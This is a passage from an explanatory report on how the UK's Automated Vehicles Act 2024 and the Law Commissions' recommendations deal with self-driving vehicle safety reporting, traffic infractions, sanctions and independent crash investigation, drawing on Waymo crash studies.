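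The Act backs these duties with criminal offences. Under section 24, a company commits an offence if it gives the Secretary of State false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide safety information that the law requires. So does anyone who destroys or alters such information to prevent accurate reporting. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Under section 25, it rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

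Individuals can be liable as well as companies. Regulations may require a company to nominate someone to be responsible for its information. If the company commits the offence, that person is also guilty unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. A senior manager who consents to the offence or connives in it is guilty too.

Together these provisions create a limited duty of candour. Providing misleading information is always an offence, but staying silent is an offence only if a regulation or notice required the company to disclose the information. A company that notices a worrying pattern in its own data may therefore have no duty to report it unless the regulations cover it.

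### Why the government rejected a numerical target

Some people suggested that the government's safety principles should include a number, such as a percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers. The Department for Transport decided against this in its June 2026 consultation paper, mainly for these reasons:

- British deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term.
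- Safety varies by type of road, and it is hard to collect enough data for particular localities.
- Official statistics may not cover the full range of collisions, and problems at some police forces have made local comparisons less reliable.
- A target set too high could delay the benefits of the technology.
- Collision figures are a lagging measure, so ministers would not have them when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle.

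The last point is a good reason not to use a numerical target for authorisation, but the Law Commissions never expected such a target to work well there. They wanted a measurable standard mainly for vehicles already on the road, whereas the department wrote the draft principles mainly for authorisation.

The shortage of data is a stronger objection. A target based on deaths would be useless for years, and even one based on injuries would need far more driving than a few small pilots can provide. But the government could still choose its measures now and publish the results with their margins of error. It could add a threshold later, since the Act allows ministers to revise the statement after consultation. A revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House of Parliament objects.

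The annual report will have to assess whether the fleet is as safe as careful and competent drivers and whether it has made roads safer, but no figure has been published for either test. Without these figures, ministers could declare success on evidence that others would consider inadequate, and it would be harder to show that a poorly performing fleet had failed. The Law Commissions wanted a measurable standard partly to prevent such disputes.

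The department is still developing the monitoring framework, which will set the safety measures. In May 2024, PACTS asked how the UK would measure the safety of automated vehicles and called for standardised metrics. Respondents to the 2025 call for evidence made many suggestions, but the department has not yet chosen between them.

### What the American evidence shows

Most of the evidence on how safely driverless fleets perform comes from Waymo in the United States. The department cited Waymo's own crash research and a study of insurance claims. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a newer one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation that insurers fund.

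| Study | Waymo miles | Comparison | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's crash research | 56.7 million | Human drivers | 85% fewer serious-injury crashes; 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists |
| Insurance claims research | 25.3 million | The overall driving population | 88% fewer property damage claims; 92% fewer bodily injury claims |
| IIHS crash study | About 50 million | Human drivers in the same places, over 222 billion miles | 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to police; 81% fewer injury crashes |

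The results of the three studies all point the same way, but they are not fully independent because the two crash studies cover many of the same journeys and all three rely on data from Waymo.

The IIHS study shows how much work it takes to compare automated vehicles fairly with human drivers. Companies have had to report even trivial incidents, such as scraping the underside of a car on the way into a car park, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, then judged that an ordinary person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo vehicles with no human driver, compared with about 200 expected at the human crash rate.

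That difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but it varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, although the sample there was small. The study also provides very little evidence about deaths, because human drivers at the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used would cause only about one death in 100 million miles, twice the distance Waymo covered.

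The figures do not apply directly to Britain, where the roads are less deadly and the benchmark is stricter than the average driver. If British drivers had half as many crashes per mile as the Americans in the study, Waymo's 68% advantage would shrink to 36%, even if its vehicles drove just as well on British roads. Comparing them with careful and competent British drivers would reduce it further. San Francisco, the densest of the four cities, may be a better guide to London than Phoenix, and Waymo's results there were much less impressive.

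We can also learn little from the studies about other companies. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because American rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the American data system was not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion. Britain could avoid this problem by using section 14 to make every company report how far its vehicles drive themselves and on what types of road.

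## What happens when a self-driving vehicle breaks a traffic rule or crashes?

In their first consultation paper, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission considered, as an example, what the law should do if a speed camera photographed a self-driving car doing 37 mph in a 30 mph zone.

### From the speed camera to the company

The process would start as it does for any other car, because a camera image does not show who or what is driving. The police would send a notice of intended prosecution to the registered keeper, who would reply that the system was driving and supply data from the car to show it. If the software seems to have caused the problem, the police would refer the case to the in-use regulator, which would ask the authorised self-driving entity how and why it happened.

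Under section 51 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, anyone who relies on the user-in-charge's immunity in a criminal court has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time. A person in the driving seat whose car kept poor records could therefore struggle to avoid a conviction for a software error.

The company responsible for a self-driving vehicle would not simply get a £130 fine for an infraction, as a human driver might. The Law Commissions suspected that most infractions would happen because a vehicle had missed a sign or was using an out-of-date map. If the map still gives the old speed limit, every car using it will speed on that road, and fining the company for one of them will not correct the map. The regulator first needs to know whether the company was slow to update the map, the owner failed to install the update or the council did not publicise the new limit properly.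 The company could challenge both the finding and any sanction.

Recommendation 21 would require the regulator to investigate traffic infractions referred to it and to apply sanctions from a flexible range if the self-driving feature was the cause. Of 71 respondents, 53 agreed that the regulator should investigate all infractions, including those that endanger nobody, and three disagreed. FirstGroup, a bus company, pointed out that a car straying into a bus lane could delay up to 100 people. The Institute of Highway Engineers thought the task would be impossibly large unless the regulator relied on reports from the police and councils. Recommendation 22 therefore called for a protocol between the regulator, the police and councils.

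The Law Commissions hoped that the regulator would also accept reports from insurers and the public, including cyclists with dashcam footage. At first, most cyclists would have to go to the police, because they would not know whether the car had been driving itself.

The Wayve cars now carrying passengers in London are outside this scheme, so the licensed driver would have to answer for the 37 mph.

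### The recommended sanctions

The Law Commissions preferred to deal with the way a vehicle drives through regulatory sanctions rather than prosecution, because criminal cases can be slow, expensive and uncertain. They reserved prosecution mainly for companies that mislead regulators or withhold safety information. Of 68 respondents, 58 supported the whole list of sanctions and one opposed it.

| Recommended sanction | When the regulator would use it | Equivalent in the Act |
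|---|---|---|
| Informal or formal warning | Usually first, while the causes are still under discussion | None needed; the government plans to start with advice and warnings |
| Civil penalty | For breaches, with the largest penalties for ignoring a compliance order | Monetary penalty notice (section 36) |
| Redress order | When an infraction harms other road users in ways that insurance does not cover | Redress notice (section 35) |
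| Compliance order | When a company must correct a fault or give users better information | Compliance notice (section 34) |
| Suspension of authorisation | In serious cases, quickly if necessary | Suspension (section 8) |
| Recommendation to withdraw authorisation | As a last resort, with the authorisation authority deciding | Withdrawal by the Secretary of State (section 8) |
| Recommendation to attend a restorative conference | After a death or serious injury, for example | None |

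For a single offence, this is gentler than the treatment a human driver gets. But a regulator can suspend the authorisation for a whole type of vehicle, whereas a court dealing with a speeding driver can ban only that driver.

The Law Commissions intended redress orders for cases such as bus passengers repeatedly delayed by self-driving cars in bus lanes, not for people injured in crashes, whom insurers already compensate. If the regulator could not identify everyone affected, the company could pay into a fund instead. Similarly, three energy companies agreed to pay £10.5 million into a redress fund after a power cut in August 2019.

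At a restorative conference, senior managers would meet an injured person or a bereaved family to explain what had happened and how they would stop it happening again. The Law Commissions cited an Australian case in which insurance managers visited Aboriginal communities that had been mis-sold policies. The managers came away ashamed, and their company agreed to compensate policyholders, pay for financial education and hold an internal inquiry. The Act does not mention these conferences, but a regulator probably does not need a statutory power to suggest one.

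Companies objected to letting a regulator order a particular technical repair. The developer Five AI warned that a compulsory change might break something that had worked. If a car hesitated when merging into a lane, its developer might prefer to fit better sensors rather than rewrite the software. Oxbotica, another developer, doubted that the regulator would have the expertise to choose the repair.

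The Law Commissions accepted this argument for technical faults. Under Recommendation 27, the regulator would tell the company what result to achieve and let it decide how. In the speeding case, the regulator could order the company to make its cars obey the new limit by a certain date, without telling it to change the map or the cameras. The regulator could be more specific about information for users, for example by requiring or banning particular words and symbols.

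Three other recommendations would limit the regulator's discretion. It would have to act transparently, proportionately and consistently (25), ministers would set maximum penalties (26), and companies could appeal (28). Recommendation 29 would let the regulator apply for search warrants. The police can get a warrant to look for evidence of a crime, but once they establish that the software was driving, there may be no crime to investigate.

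### Why there is no complete digital rulebook

Writing all traffic rules in a form that software could follow would make it easier to tell whether a vehicle had broken one. Some rules are already becoming more exact. In December 2021, for example, the government proposed that drivers should leave at least 1.5 metres when passing cyclists at lower speeds.

The Law Commissions nevertheless rejected a complete digital rulebook because nobody can predict every situation on the road. Mobileye, which develops driving technology, disagreed and offered its own mathematical safety model as a basis for one. It also wanted vehicles to be able to break road rules when doing so was safe and would avoid a collision. This is hard to reconcile with a complete rulebook unless the rulebook also defines every justified exception.

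In Recommendation 31, the Law Commissions instead asked the government to set up a forum where developers, regulators and the public could discuss how road rules should apply to automated driving. The forum would advise governments and councils but have no power to change the rules. Of 75 respondents, 71 supported the idea and nobody opposed it.

### How the Act deals with infractions

Section 44 of the Act defines a traffic infraction much as the Law Commissions did. A self-driving vehicle commits one if it does something that would make a human driver guilty of an offence or liable to a penalty charge. The regulator must assume that it can prove nothing about that driver's state of mind. Speeding therefore counts, because it is an offence whatever the driver's state of mind, but an offence that requires intent does not.

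The duty to investigate is looser than the one proposed in Recommendation 21. Section 39 requires the Secretary of State to make "effective and proportionate" arrangements for identifying relevant incidents, inquiring into their causes and deciding whether to take enforcement action. An incident is relevant if it involves an authorised vehicle in a public place and gives grounds for asking whether an enforcement power has become available. Any infraction could meet that definition, but according to the call for evidence that Lightwood announced in December 2025, not every infraction would warrant an investigation. The regulator would consider the harm done and the risk of future harm.

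Leaving some infractions uninvestigated will save work, but it could hide serious faults. One car doing 37 mph may look trivial even if thousands of others have the same outdated map. The regulator will need to record and compare the infractions it does not investigate, or it will lose much of the early warning the Law Commissions wanted them to provide.

Under the Act, a vehicle travels "legally" if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Yet a single infraction is enough under section 8 for the Secretary of State to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's agreement, so one speeding car could, in law, lead to a whole fleet being taken off the road. The Secretary of State can also suspend an authorisation on suspicion while inquiring further.

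In practice this is unlikely. The government plans to consider how serious the infraction was, what caused it, whether it had happened before and how well the company had complied with other rules. Companies can also appeal. The regulator has a milder option that was not in the Law Commissions' list, which is to vary the authorisation. For example, it could keep the cars off certain types of road until the company has solved the problem.

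Section 34 allows a compliance notice to specify a result instead of a method, but does not require it to. The Act therefore does not rule out the technical orders that industry feared.

Ministers still have to set the maximum penalties. The call for evidence described three ways to do this, with examples from other laws:

- a share of turnover, such as the 10% limit in the Gas Act 1986
- a fixed sum, such as the £2 million limit for some breaches of the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006
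- whichever is higher of the two, as in the Data Protection Act 2018, where the figures are £17.5 million and 4% of worldwide turnover

It asked which of several bands a fixed limit should fall in, from under £10 million to over £25 million. The choice between British and worldwide turnover could matter more, because a large foreign company might earn very little in Britain at first. Even a high percentage of its British turnover would then be a small penalty. Section 36 lets ministers count the turnover of connected companies, which would help if a small subsidiary held the authorisation. PACTS lists regulations on monetary penalties among the legislation still expected.

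### Investigating crashes without assigning blame

Enforcement can establish that a company broke a rule but may not explain everything that contributed to a crash. In Recommendation 32, the Law Commissions called for an independent unit to investigate serious, complex and high-profile collisions involving automated vehicles. Of 82 respondents, 67 agreed and four disagreed. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents expected automated cars to fail in ways unfamiliar to police officers and coroners. Oxbotica thought such a unit might notice if an odd road layout was confusing several companies' systems.

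The models were the branches that investigate air, marine and rail accidents. They look for causes and recommend improvements but do not punish anyone, so witnesses have less reason to hide mistakes. Police investigations have a different purpose. Arnold and Perren (2022) noted in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a TRL study for the Department for Transport, that police investigations end once officers have established a criminal case.

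A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how much an investigation could miss if it stopped at the immediate cause. A test vehicle hit and killed a pedestrian at 39 mph while the person in the driving seat was distracted by a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the automated system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but never recognised them as a pedestrian or predicted their path. The company had turned off the car's original emergency braking system, removed a second operator from its tests and rarely checked how its operators behaved. The board recommended that the federal regulator and the state of Arizona examine companies' safety plans more closely.

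### The inspectors and their powers

Section 60 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State to appoint at least one inspector of automated vehicle incidents. Under section 61, the inspectors' main purpose is to understand and reduce the risks of harm from these vehicles, and their purpose does not include establishing blame or liability. These provisions are not yet in force.

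Inspectors will be able to investigate more than the Law Commissions envisaged in Recommendation 32. Section 62 covers any incident on a road that arises from the presence of an authorised vehicle and causes damage or could have done so. That includes near misses and crashes in which the self-driving vehicle was not at fault. But inspectors may choose whether to investigate, even after a death. They would have no power to investigate a crash involving a pilot vehicle that has a permit but no authorisation.

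Inspectors can demand information and order people not to disturb evidence (section 63). They can direct traffic (section 65) and search premises with a warrant, or without one in urgent cases (section 64). Obstructing or knowingly misleading an inspector carries a sentence of up to two years in prison. Inspectors can also require the police to share evidence and to let inspectors interview a witness first, even if that person is a suspect, although regulations may restrict this power (section 67).

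The inspectors' report cannot give an opinion on blame, but section 68 allows it to include findings from which readers could infer blame. Section 73 makes it an offence to disclose the information inspectors gather or use it for another purpose without legal authority. The government expects the inspectors' recommendations to be non-binding.

The inspectors' independence is less secure than their powers. They will be civil servants appointed by the Secretary of State, who also authorises the vehicles and sets the inspectors' terms of service, so an inspector might have to conclude that their own department should never have authorised a vehicle. The government has promised regulations to protect their independence, and notes that the air, marine and rail branches also operate independently within the department. Much else about the investigation function also depends on regulations. A memorandum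 on the Bill published by UK Parliament lists 12 delegated powers for that function alone.

### TRL's design and the missing road safety branch

Arnold and Perren designed their process for a limited early deployment of driverless vehicles travelling at no more than 20 mph. The police would see reports from the public first, because they normally have 14 days to warn a human driver of a prosecution for offences such as speeding. The police would tell the manufacturer about any incident involving its vehicle, and the manufacturer would have a legal duty to inform the regulator.

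The regulator would then assess how serious the incident was and how likely it was to happen again. An independent investigator would examine all severe collisions at first, along with other cases at the regulator's request. As reports accumulated, the investigator would spend more time looking for patterns across them. Arnold and Perren wanted manufacturers to share the lessons, so that a dangerous situation encountered by one company's vehicle could help improve every other company's vehicles.

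They expected the Road Safety Investigation Branch to be able to take on this work. The government had announced the branch in June 2022, after a research project and a public consultation. It was to study all kinds of crashes, mostly by analysing data instead of visiting the scene. The Law Commissions had also preferred a general branch, if the government created one, because many crashes would involve both self-driving and conventional vehicles.

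But three and a half years later, Lightwood's call for evidence listed only the air, marine and rail branches as existing transport investigation branches. Automated vehicles may therefore have their own crash inspectors before ordinary cars do, even though ordinary cars cause nearly all the deaths.

### One crash, three investigations

Suppose the Act is fully in force and the same car, still doing 37 mph in a 30 mph zone, hits a cyclist after a van pulls out in front of it. The manufacturer keeps the car's driving records on a server abroad. The police want the records to find out whether the van driver committed an offence. The regulator wants to know why the car was speeding and whether to suspend its authorisation. The inspectors want to understand everything that contributed to the crash, including how the council communicated the new speed limit.

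The digital records should be fairly easy to share, since everyone can have a copy. Getting them from abroad may be harder, and the government has asked for ideas on how inspectors could do it. The car's computer is harder to share, because only one team can examine it at a time and some tests could destroy evidence. The inspectors can order the police not to touch it, unless regulations set a different rule. Arnold and Perren, by contrast, thought a no-blame investigation might sometimes have to wait for the police to finish.

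Suppose an engineer tells the inspectors that managers ignored a warning about the map. The government plans a "data-sharing firewall" to stop the regulator from obtaining evidence from the inspectors. Sharing the engineer's statement would save time, but the engineer might say less if the statement could go straight to the regulator, which can penalise the company.

The firewall would protect the statement but not the underlying facts. The regulator could still interview the engineer under section 18 or demand the manufacturer's emails under section 17. It could also use the inspectors' published report to work out what to ask. The car's records will often be the best evidence, and the regulator can get them directly from the company, so the firewall will mainly protect the inspectors' analysis and what people tell them.

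It is less clear whether the police or a court could obtain the engineer's statement. Arnold and Perren expected the police to exchange evidence with both the regulator and the no-blame investigators where possible. Section 73 permits disclosure under other legislation, but ministers can make regulations that block such disclosure and decide whether courts may use the information as evidence. Until ministers make those regulations, inspectors cannot tell a witness with confidence who else might see their statement.

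A strict firewall could also be dangerous if the inspectors discovered that thousands of other cars had the same map, because they would need to warn people before finishing their report. Section 72 lets them publish safety information, so they could issue a public warning, and the regulator could act on it without seeing the engineer's statement.
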